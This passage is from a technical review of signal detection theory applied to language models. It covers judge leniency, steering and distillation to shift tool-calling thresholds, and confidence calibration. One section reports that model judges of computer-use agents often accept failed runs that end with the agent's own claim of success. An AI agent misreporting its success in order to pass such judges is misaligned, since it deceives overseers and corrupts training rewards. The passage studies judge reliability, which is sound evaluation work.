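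Correct labels from another source avoid this circularity. Zhu wrote the short science answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 marked, and so knew which checklist points each one contained. The model gave credit for 10.4% of the points the answers lacked and withheld it for only 0.1% of the points they contained. Its overall error rate was low, and that figure alone would not show that nearly all the errors favoured the student. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those points might help more than telling the model to be stricter.

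The same issue affects comparisons over time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that scores can change when a benchmark replaces its judge, and that accuracy alone can't show whether the new judge is more capable or differently biased.

### Judges of computer tasks

Researchers also use models to judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, both to evaluate and to train agents. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 such judges on 1,019 recorded runs, 57% of which human annotators had marked as failures. The judges received a text record of every step and the last five screenshots.

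The table shows four judges with nearly the same accuracy. Its last two columns follow from the two rates before them, with failed runs as the signal and rejection as yes, so a positive c means leniency:

| | Accuracy | Failed runs rejected | Successful runs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 87.9% | 86.8% | 2.29 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 2.27 | 0.01 |
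| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 79.8% | 96.6% | 2.66 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 80.3% | 97.5% | 2.81 | 0.55 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash are equally accurate as judges, but GPT-5.4 wrongly accepts 13% of failed runs and Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepts 20%. The two are not interchangeable in training, where each wrongful acceptance rewards an agent for a task it did not complete. Most of the 27 judges were lenient, and across all of them wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections by three to one.

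The higher d' of the lenient judges doesn't prove that they discriminate better. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, accepted more than half of the failed runs and nearly all the successful ones. Its accuracy was only 69%, but its d' of about 2.6 matched that of Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge. On 284 hard cases, where failures look much like successes, its d' was close to zero, while that of Claude Opus 4.8 was about 1.0. Failed runs probably vary more than successful ones, from blatant failures to well-disguised ones. This difference in spread would inflate the d' of a judge that rejects only the blatant failures.

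The judges were lenient partly because they relied on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of each step, 23% of the verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7 points on average. Changing the screenshots altered only 5% to 7% of the verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness. The failures that judges missed were typically runs that ended with a claim of success.

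This seems to contradict the restaurant study, where no account, however confident, led checkers to miss more mistakes. The tasks differ in how easily a checker can find the contrary evidence. In the restaurant study, a review that revealed the mistake was always among a handful of short excerpts. In a run of up to 100 steps, the sign of failure may be a detail in one screenshot, or may not appear in the last five screenshots. An agent's account may therefore make a judge more suspicious when the judge can check it and more trusting otherwise. No experiment has varied only how visible the evidence is, and Chen and colleagues propose testing hidden mistakes next.

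### Rubrics and examples

The most direct way to change a judge's leniency is to tell it how strict to be. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four models a strict and a lenient set of rules for deciding whether an AI's behaviour was safe. Switching to the lenient rules changed 32% to 70.5% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and at least 99% of those changes were from unsafe to safe. Verdicts changed more often in ambiguous cases than in clear ones, as expected if ambiguous cases lie closer to the threshold. But 30% to 68% of the verdicts in clear cases also changed.

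A judge following the rules should shift this way, so the shift isn't a bias in itself. But it means two safety scores are comparable only if the judges used the same rules. The wide range also shows that the same change of wording moves some models' thresholds much further than others'.

Worked examples in the prompt can move a model's threshold in either direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), four models judged whether AI responses violated human rights. Without examples, Fanar was too lenient, missing 14 to 20 violations for every acceptable response it wrongly flagged. With examples, the ratio fell to about five to one. ChatGPT was too strict, with more wrong flags than missed violations, and examples narrowed that gap too. Fanar's figures don't capture the whole problem, because its safety filter often refused to judge responses that contained violations.

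## Changing the threshold through steering and training

Prompts are an imprecise way to set a threshold because their effect varies so much between models. Developers with access to a model's output probabilities, activations or weights can adjust the threshold more directly.

### The most a threshold change can gain

On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of noise cases that get a no:

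accuracy = [Φ(d'/2 − c) + Φ(d'/2 + c)] / 2

Accuracy is highest at c = 0, where it equals Φ(d'/2). A model with a d' of 1 and a c of 1 gets 62% right. Moving c to 0 raises this to 69%, and moving it further, to −1, lowers accuracy back to 62%. A model with the same d' that starts at c = 0.3 gets 68% right, so moving c to 0 adds less than one percentage point.

If a change to a model raises accuracy above this limit, it has probably improved discrimination as well. *CAST* (2026) redirects a vision-language model's attention to stop it from reporting objects that are not in the picture, and describes the result as a reduction in "yes-bias". On 3,000 questions about whether an object was present, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.6%. The original answers had a d' of 2.23 and a c of −0.21, so moving the threshold alone could have raised accuracy only to 86.7%. In a second set of questions, the original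 c was −0.06, so there was almost no bias to correct, yet accuracy rose from 88.1% to 90.2%.

The limit is exact only if the two bell curves have equal spread. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) raised a medical image model's threshold for a yes output from a probability of 0.5 to 0.899. The hit rate fell from 99.4% to 74.0% and the false-alarm rate from 89.2% to 18.1%, so average accuracy on the two classes rose from 55% to 78%. The original rates imply a d' of 1.27 and a limit of 74%. The model's scores didn't change, so its discrimination can't have improved, and the gain beyond the limit must come from the shape of the curves or from error in estimating a rate so close to 100%. The figures for *CAST* are therefore good but not conclusive evidence of better discrimination.

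### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it works on an answer. To find a suitable vector, Dong and colleagues ran each model on the FLIPACT questions about tools and recorded its activations at the last position of the prompt, 60% of the way through the network. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicted the model's own yes or no from those activations. The correct answers played no part. The regression's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction ŵ, which they added to the activations h with a strength λ:

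h ← h + λŵ

The effect was tested on 600 When2Call requests, half of which justified a tool call. The strength chosen for each model was the one that lowered c the most while keeping d' within 25% of its original value.

| | c before | c after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.18 | −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.39 | −0.13 | −3.2 |
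| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.10 | 0.01 | +0.5 |
| Phi-4 | −0.30 | −0.33 | −3.8 |

Any large enough disturbance can change a model's answers, so the researchers also added random directions of the same length. In the first three models, ŵ moved the threshold at least three times as far as the random directions did. In Qwen3.5-27B, it moved the threshold no further than a random direction. In Phi-4, the shift was not reliable when the researchers chose the steering strength on one half of the requests and measured the effect on the other half. Of the 16 models tested, 11 moved significantly towards calling tools. Only four of those 11 also passed both the comparison with random directions and a second check, in which the researchers removed from ŵ the directions associated with refusal, sycophancy and general engagement.

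In Mistral-Small-24B, c ended closer to neutral, which should have raised accuracy on a balanced test, but accuracy fell. Steering must have lowered the model's discrimination too, as the 25% rule allows. The effect was closer to a pure threshold change on FLIPACT itself, where the researchers fitted the direction on one half of the questions and tested it on the other. In Qwen3.5-9B, c fell from 0.75 to 0.42, d' changed by only −0.02, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points, about what the accuracy formula predicts.

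Shi and colleagues steered in the opposite direction, to stop models from calling tools too readily. They had estimated each model's bias towards calling as the constant β₀ in a logistic curve with slope β. Shifting the balance of internal features by −β₀/β should cancel it, so the size of the correction follows from the measured bias. They compared this with adding a sentence that told the model to ask before acting when details were missing. They report accuracy on each kind of request, from which d' and c follow if every error on the no-call requests was an unnecessary call:

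| d' and c | Original | Steered | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44, −1.03 | 1.42, −0.68 | 1.22, 0.14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.49, −1.06 | 1.50, −0.64 | 1.28, 0.18 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.99, −0.89 | 1.01, −0.61 | 0.87, 0.14 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.19, −0.81 | 1.17, −0.69 | 0.77, 0.75 |

In these four models, steering moved the threshold and left d' almost unchanged. The added sentence moved the threshold much further and lowered d', although unequal spreads could explain some of that drop. Steering didn't help the two Gemma 3 models. The 4-billion-parameter version barely changed, and the 1-billion-parameter version lost 1.6 points of overall accuracy.

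In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together as steering towards refusal got stronger, as would be expected from a threshold change. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes conditional methods that add the refusal direction only when a prompt's activations resemble those of malicious prompts. That resemblance is a second source of evidence about the request, so conditional steering can improve discrimination, which a threshold change alone cannot do.

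### How pure the shift is

Steering can lower d' without making the model discriminate worse. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) steered a vision-language model that assesses photographs of buildings after an earthquake and marks unsafe ones red. The steering direction was the difference between average activations for frightening and neutral photographs, excluding pictures of damaged buildings. Steering raised hits from 10 to 28 of 37 unsafe buildings, and false alarms from 0 to 10 of the other 28. The threshold c fell from 1.35 to −0.16, and d' from 1.52 to 1.03.

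Zhou also left the activations unchanged and lowered the probability needed for a red mark until the model marked as many buildings as it had with steering. This lowered d' to 0.53 even though the model's scores had not changed, so the drop to 1.03 with steering does not prove that steering harmed discrimination. Zhou concludes that steering preserves discrimination better than adjusting the output does, but the two methods differed by only three hits and three false alarms.

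The model in this study first describes the photographs and then gives a verdict. Steering it only during the description produced 94% of the increase in hits, while steering it only during the verdict, with the description held fixed, produced 6%. The apparent drop in threshold therefore came mostly from a change in how the model reported the evidence. The average severity of the descriptions also rose when Zhou subtracted the fear direction, which eliminated red marks altogether, so more alarming descriptions alone do not explain the increase in hits.

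Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, directly measured how much of an intervention's effect was a pure threshold shift. They asked audio models whether people describing a picture were cognitively healthy or impaired, then switched off 0.5% of the neurons in part of the network, chosen because they were active more often for one group than the other. In Kimi-Audio, this reversed the model's answer for 88% of the healthy speakers it had classified correctly, compared with 16% for random neurons. A pure threshold shift would add the same constant to the log-odds for every speaker. For the four sets of neurons with the largest effects, such a constant explained 61% to 91% of the squared change in log-odds. The AUC fell by 0.06 and 0.04 for two of the sets and hardly changed for the other two.

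Prompts can shift the threshold with at least as little effect on discrimination. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of misinformation, several kinds of added text, including an unrelated message, raised the criterion c by about 0.3 in Llama-3.1-8B and changed the AUC, which measures discrimination, by less than 0.005.

### Distillation from a steered copy

Steering has to run every time the model answers. To build the shift into the weights instead, Dong and colleagues used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. The teacher was the model with steering switched on. The student was the same model without steering, plus a small set of trainable weights. For each question q, training reduced the gap between the probabilities that the teacher (p_T) and the student (p_S) gave to each possible next word w:

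L = Σ_q Σ_w p_T(w | q) × ln[p_T(w | q) / p_S(w | q)]

This loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the teacher gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30% while the student gives them 40% and 60%, the question adds 0.18 to the loss. Like steering, this training did not use the correct answers.

The researchers trained four models on half of the FLIPACT questions and tested them on the other half, which shared no situations or tools with the first. They repeated every training run three times. As before, τ is the threshold and the slope a measures discrimination:

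| | τ before | τ after | a before | a after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 65% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.17 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59% | 62% |

The threshold moved towards acting in all four models, although the change in Gemma was just short of significant. Teachers steered in a random direction of the same length moved the threshold at most a fifth as far. This is a weak control, because the random directions disturbed the answers 8 to 40 times less than the real direction did. The researchers therefore strengthened two random directions per model until they disturbed the log-odds about as much as the real direction. Four of these eight strengthened directions made the model give the same answer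 to everything, and the other four did not move the threshold towards acting.

No model's slope changed significantly, but this doesn't show that discrimination stayed the same. In Mistral-Small-24B the slope fell by 0.17 with a standard error of 0.10, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.37 (more than half of the original slope) to a small gain. Changes in discrimination are also harder to detect than changes in threshold. Because d' is the difference between two z-values and c is half their sum, d' has twice the margin of error. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) makes this point about its own results, in which c moved in the same direction in all 15 comparisons and no change in d' was significant.

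An equivalence test showed that the slope changed by less than 0.12 in Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but the test was inconclusive for the other two models. The 0.12 bound is loose, since it is a third of Gemma's original slope.

Most of the shift was a stronger preference for the word "yes". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question so that "no" favoured using the tool, the trained models chose to act less often than before training. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the share of decisions to act rose by 30 percentage points with the original wording and fell by 11 with the reversed wordings, whereas a general readiness to act would have raised both.

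Distillation can also have side effects that steering does not. *VERS* (2026) steered a model to reason more briefly and then trained a student on the shortened reasoning. The student lost more accuracy than the steered model did, though the experiment can't separate the effects of steering, training, and choosing the shortest texts.

### Effects on other benchmarks

Dong and colleagues tested the distilled models on six other benchmarks. Four require a model to judge whether to call a tool, whether a needed function is available, or whether a problem contains enough information. The other two test planning, such as judging whether one step must come before another. In all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they could score, c moved towards acting. The shifts ranged from 0.04–0.07 on When2Call to 0.55–1.97 on QuestBench.

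The evidence that discrimination stayed the same is stronger here than on FLIPACT. On the five benchmarks where the researchers could read log-odds, equivalence tests put every change in AUC within ±0.02. For a model with a d' of 1, that is about ±0.09 in d'.

A result on QuestBench shows why the AUC is a better measure than d'. After distillation, Qwen3-8B's d' rose by 0.72 while its AUC fell by 0.01. The model's z-ROC slope was 1.42 instead of 1, so a threshold shift of 1.99 would by itself raise d' by about 0.69.

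Accuracy mostly changed as expected from a threshold shift. It rose by 1 to 6 percentage points in all ten cases where the model had acted too rarely. In 12 of the 13 cases where the model had acted too often, accuracy fell by up to 4 points or changed by less than the margin of error. In the other case, Mistral-Small-24B lost nearly 10 points on When2Tool, because it already answered yes in almost every case where yes was correct and the shift could only add false alarms.

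The researchers trained two more students from a teacher with a constant added to its score for "yes", to check whether distillation had passed on anything beyond a preference for that word. On the four benchmarks with yes/no answers, these students moved at least as far as the ones trained from a steered teacher. On the two without such answers, the steered teacher's students moved further in every run. Distillation therefore seems to change more than the preference for a word, but the additional effect is small. On When2Call, the two kinds of student differed by only 0.03 to 0.04 in c.

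### Adding a constant to one answer

A fixed push towards acting is a poor remedy when some models already act too readily. Steering the five models from the first experiment in that direction lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Dong and colleagues then used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength, or to decide not to steer at all. They used the same procedure to choose a constant to add to the log-odds of the answer, which requires no access to the model's activations:

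| | Combinations | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steering towards acting | 25 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Steering chosen on 50 examples | 25 | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| Constant chosen on 50 examples | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The constant did at least as well as the chosen steering in 19 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4 on When2Tool, the constant raised balanced accuracy by 10.7 points, while steering raised it by 8.4. This result is expected if steering mainly adds an offset to the log-odds. Steering is still useful when there is no fixed answer word to adjust, such as in free-text replies.

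Researchers have corrected models' preferences for particular answers in this way since at least 2021. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that recent models, including those that reason in writing, can still strongly favour yes or no. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a "yes" combines a verdict, a word and a position in the list of options. A constant fitted to one wording may therefore make the answers worse when the wording changes.

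### Training on labelled decisions

A model has to discriminate better to improve beyond what threshold changes allow. Dong and colleagues trained the same four models on the correct answers to 1,203 FLIPACT questions. The slope rose by 0.5 to 1.2, and accuracy on new questions rose by 17 to 24 points, to between 78% and 83%. Distillation had added at most 5 points. The threshold also moved close to zero. Training on shuffled labels lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points, so practice with the format alone cannot explain the gains.

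The gain did not carry over to other benchmarks, where d' rose in some models and fell in others, and training on shuffled labels produced changes of similar size. The models had apparently learned to judge physical tools, which helps little in deciding whether to call a software tool. In Laubrock's experiment, training on correct authorship labels helped with some new kinds of text but reversed the judgment on chat messages.

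The mix of examples in the training data can also move the threshold. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when to join a group conversation. Speaking was the right choice at about 13% of the moments tested. They used only examples in which the model's own reasoning had already led to the right decision, so it could learn little about difficult cases. When half of the training examples called for speaking, the model interrupted too often, and a score that weights speaking and silence equally fell from 0.54 to 0.36. The AUC was 0.64 before training and 0.66 after it, which suggests that mainly the threshold had moved, although the confidence interval for the second figure is wide (0.58 to 0.74). The score also fell, to 0.46, when the training data had the correct 13% share, so the mix of examples can't explain the whole drop.

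Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct decisions, also changed which errors it made more than how well it discriminated. Missed opportunities to speak fell from 58% to 40% and unwanted interruptions rose from 23% to 33%, while the AUC stayed at 0.64. Mendi and Bent attribute the lack of improvement in AUC to the training method, which compares several attempts at the same decision and learns only from their differences, so it learns nothing when the model makes the same wrong decision every time. However, a run with five to ten times as much usable feedback did no better, so this can't be the only obstacle.

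## Whether a model's confidence tracks its own correctness

In the experiments so far, models judged requests, texts, tools and other models' work. Signal detection theory can also describe how well a model judges its own answers. Right answers are the signal, wrong answers are the noise, and the model's confidence is the evidence.

Psychologists call discrimination about the world type 1 and discrimination about one's own answers type 2. A model that labels sentences as positive or negative in tone makes a type 1 decision about each sentence. If it also rates its confidence in each label, type 2 discrimination is how well those ratings separate its correct labels from its mistakes. The type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers given with high confidence, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. The type 2 AUC measures how well confidence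 ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time but gives every answer the same confidence rating has a type 2 AUC of only 0.5.

### Temperature changes the answers too

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli put 8,000 factual questions to three small models at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Confidence was again the average log-probability of the answer's words. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The model gives each possible next word i a score z, and the temperature T divides every score before the scores become probabilities:

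p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

If two words' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring word gets 73% of their combined probability at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2.

Cacioli expected temperature to act like a change of rewards in an experiment with people, which moves the threshold and leaves discrimination alone. Temperature doesn't alter the scores, only how they turn into responses. The prediction was therefore that c would change and the AUC would not. In fact both changed, as these figures for one of the two question sets show:

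| | AUC at T = 0.1 | AUC at T = 2 | c at T = 0.1 | c at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.74 | 0.81 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.62 | 0.76 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.75 | 0.86 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

On both question sets, the AUC rose by between 0.071 and 0.146, while accuracy fell. The base model answered 59.2% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest.

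The comparison with rewards fails because a person in such an experiment sees the same stimulus whatever the rewards, whereas changing a model's temperature changes its answers, which are the cases being judged right or wrong. At a low temperature, most mistakes are answers to which the model assigns high probability. At a high temperature, it also makes mistakes by drawing an improbable word, and these mistakes probably stand out by their low log-probability. A higher AUC would then mean that the model makes more errors that are easy to spot, not that it knows more.

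Part of the rise may also come from the analysis. Cacioli sorted the log-probabilities into 20 levels of equal width, with boundaries fixed at T = 1. If most answers fall into a few levels at low temperatures, many right and wrong answers tie, which pulls the AUC towards 0.5. Using levels with equal numbers of answers hardly changed the AUC in Cacioli's own check. But in a later analysis of the same models' answers, levels of this kind gave Mistral an AUC of 0.86 at T = 1, compared with 0.71 in the original.

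The values of c need even more caution, because none of these models chose whether to accept or reject its own answer. The researcher set the threshold on the log-probabilities. If the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers were equally spread out, a c of −2.85 would put about 98% of the wrong answers above the threshold. At higher temperatures the model draws less probable words, so fewer answers exceed a fixed threshold and c rises, although the model has not become more cautious. The same caution applies to comparing the two Llama models, which had similar discrimination at T = 1 but values of c that differed by 0.48. Cacioli reads this as a sign that post-training mainly changes how readily a model responds, but it may only mean that post-training raised the answers' log-probabilities overall.

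When Cacioli prompted the post-trained models to be conservative, Llama declined to answer 10.6% of the questions and Mistral 8.0%, which is closer to a real choice. Discrimination (d_a) among the remaining answers fell slightly, by between 0.11 and 0.25.

Log-probability is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because it depends on wording as well as content. Cacioli found that the reference answers had no higher log-probability than the models' own wrong answers in most conditions, but much higher log-probability than wrong answers picked at random (d_a of 1.7 to 3.4). The models did contain information about which answers were true, but they could assign a wrong answer in their own wording as much probability as a correct answer worded by someone else.

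### Scoring errors

To apply signal detection theory to right and wrong answers, a researcher has to know which answers are correct. A program marked the answers by comparing them with a list of accepted ones. People checked 1,200 of its decisions and found that it had rejected 30.1% of the correct answers and accepted 1.3% of the incorrect ones. Cacioli argued at first that the rejected correct answers lowered every result equally and so did not affect comparisons.

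The corrected version of a second study shows that this was wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, added Gemma 2 9B to the three original models, which brought the total to 224,000 trials. The program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed when the right answer stood inside a longer sentence and some models wrote longer sentences than others. Cacioli changed the program to accept such answers and recalculated everything. These are the results at T = 1 on the larger question set:

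| | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new labels | AUC, old labels | AUC, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The least accurate model had the most informative confidence with the old labels, but not with the corrected ones. The correction also weakens the temperature study's conclusion that Mistral discriminates between its right and wrong answers better than Llama 3 Instruct. The study reported a d_a of 1.97 for Mistral and 1.39 for Llama. With the corrected labels and equally filled levels, Mistral's d_a is 1.12 and Llama's is 1.35.

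Correct answers also no longer have the wider spread of log-probabilities in every model. The z-ROC slopes are now 0.78 for Mistral, 0.91 for Llama 3 Instruct, 1.01 for Gemma and 1.18 for the base model, so in the base model the wrong answers vary more. This change comes mostly from how the levels were set, since the base model's slope was already 1.18 with the old labels. The new labels are still imperfect, since 18.4% of the answers that the program still rejects are correct. That share differs between models by a factor of 2.4.

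### How much of the evidence confidence uses

Type 2 discrimination depends partly on type 1 discrimination. Someone who can barely tell two things apart has little evidence for judging which of their choices were right. For an ideal observer with a neutral threshold and a finely graded scale, the type 2 AUC is about 0.92 when d' is 3.24 and 0.70 when d' is 1.26. A lower AUC on a harder task is therefore not a sign of poorer self-knowledge.

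Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d', which is the d' an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings in the data. Suppose a judge has a d' of 2 and a neutral threshold, and is highly confident whenever the evidence is more than 1 unit from that threshold. The theory predicts high confidence for 59% of the right answers and 14% of the wrong ones. A second judge makes the same choices, but is highly confident in 59% of the right answers and 36% of the wrong ones. An ideal observer would show that pattern with a d' of 1, so the second judge's meta-d' is 1.

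Dividing meta-d' by d' gives the share of the available evidence that the ratings reflect. The ratio is 1 for the first judge and 0.5 for the second. It can exceed 1 if the judge gains more information between the choice and the rating.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the measure to language models in the way psychologists apply it to people. Three models sorted sentences into two classes and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, with 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task. Each cell gives d', the ratio and the type 2 AUC:

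| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Mistral Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative in tone | 3.24, 0.86, 0.87 | 3.24, 0.69, 0.80 | 3.27, 0.90, 0.85 |
| From speech or writing | 2.31, 0.87, 0.73 | 2.52, 0.65, 0.63 | 2.30, 0.77, 0.67 |
| "The" deleted or not | 2.84, 0.83, 0.77 | 1.26, 0.71, 0.57 | 1.24, 0.69, 0.55 |

DeepSeek's ratio hardly changes on the deletion task, so its confidence reflected about the same share of a much smaller amount of evidence. Its AUC alone would suggest that it had lost nearly all insight into its own errors. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. For example, DeepSeek's AUC on tone is higher than Mistral's on speech and writing, but its ratio is lower.

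The ratio has its usual meaning in this design because the choice and the rating are separate outputs and d' is calculated from the choices alone. All nine ratios were below 1, so the ratings always reflected only part of the evidence behind the choices. The ratio still assumes bell curves of equal spread, and psychologists have found that it depends somewhat on d' and on a general tendency towards high ratings.

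Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models adjusted their choices to the stakes. When the prompt described one of the two answers as risky, GPT-5 gave that answer less often in all three tasks, and its threshold moved by 0.68 to 1.40. DeepSeek's moved by only 0.08 to 0.10 on the tone task. On the deletion task, GPT-5's discrimination also changed, with d' differing by about 40% between risk conditions.

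### When the ratio compares a number with itself

An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported the same ratio for answers to open questions, and Cacioli has since withdrawn it. A model that answers "Who painted this?" doesn't choose between two classes, so there is no type 1 d' to calculate. The earlier version treated correct and incorrect answers as the two classes and log-probability as the evidence, and calculated both d' and meta-d' from them. But the chance that a correct answer has a high log-probability is the type 2 hit rate, so the ratio divides type 2 discrimination by itself.

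If the two curves have equal spread, the ratio is 1 whether the model's confidence is excellent or nearly useless. If the spreads differ, the ratio depends on where the cuts fall. The earlier example with a slope of 0.6 had a d' of 1.2 at one cut and 2.0 at another, so the ratio could be 0.6 or 1.7 for confidence of the same quality. Cacioli found that the models' ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their z-ROC slopes, which suggests that the ratios mainly reflected unequal spread. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) likewise restricts meta-d' to tasks with two alternatives.

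The replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and I is how much knowing the model's confidence reduces it. Suppose a model has high confidence in half its answers and low confidence in the rest, and is right on 80% of the high-confidence answers and 20% of the low-confidence ones. It is right half the time overall, so H is 1 bit. Knowing its confidence reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so I is 0.28 bits, or 28% of H.

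With the new labels, this share ranged from 0.15 for Gemma to 0.30 for the Llama base model. The four models ranked in the same order as by AUC, so using the share corrected little in this sample. As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, the share hardly changed in three of the four models, although accuracy fell. Confidence became clearly more informative only in the base model.

The differences matter for a system that withholds its least confident answers. Keeping only the half of its answers with the highest log-probabilities raised the base model's accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0%. Gemma's accuracy rose less, from 62.7% to 80.1%, but was still higher than the base model's.

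In a two-choice task, the sign of the log-odds gives the choice and their size gives the confidence, so meta-d' would again use the same number for both. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* instead tests whether a model, like an ideal observer, becomes more confident when right and less confident when wrong as the evidence in a picture gets stronger. An ideal observer's errors on strong evidence are narrow misses, so its confidence in them is low. Qwen2.5-7B showed this pattern in three visual tasks, including one on contrast. Among pictures of equal difficulty, larger log-odds also meant a better chance of being right. The pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning, although the log-odds still predicted correctness there.

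### Confidence in words and in probabilities

A model can also state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. Steyvers and Peters (2025) report in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that studies consistently found that word probabilities separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports the same result for seven models tested in English and African languages.

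The comparison depends on where researchers read the probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five open models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, then measured how probable the model found that answer after different prompts. The AUCs are averages over four question sets:

| Measure of confidence | AUC |
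|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.70 |
| Word probability after the question alone | 0.57 |
| Word probability after a request for a short guess | 0.72 |
| Word probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.76 |

Given the question alone, a model would probably have written a full sentence, so a short guess gets a low probability even when the model is sure of its content. The fairest comparison measures probabilities after the prompt that produced the answer, and there they do slightly better than the stated numbers. Researchers who measured them after the bare question would have concluded that the stated numbers do better.

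A model's stated confidence carries information beyond its word probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activations just after an answer explained 38% of the variation in its stated confidence that word probabilities could not account for. That extra information is not necessarily about whether the answer is correct.

Models use few of the available numbers when they state their confidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that in six models, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of all responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. Small models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Identical ratings can't separate right answers from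 wrong ones, even if the model represents the difference internally.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which raised their ratio of meta-d' to d' from 0.92 to 0.95 in GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they calculate both d' and meta-d' from the confidence ratings of right and wrong answers, using different cuts, so their ratios have the flaw that led Cacioli to withdraw the measure. Meta-d' also rose, and it still measures how well ratings above a fixed cut separate right answers from wrong ones. However, the ratings bunch at a few values, and a new scale can move a bunch across the cut without making the ratings more informative, so comparing AUCs would be more convincing.

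### Stated confidence in frontier models

Developers of the strongest models often don't reveal word probabilities, so most of the evidence about these models concerns stated confidence. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions about changes in land from satellite images:

| | Type 2 AUC | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Answers with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy of those answers |
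|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 89.1% | 84.9% |

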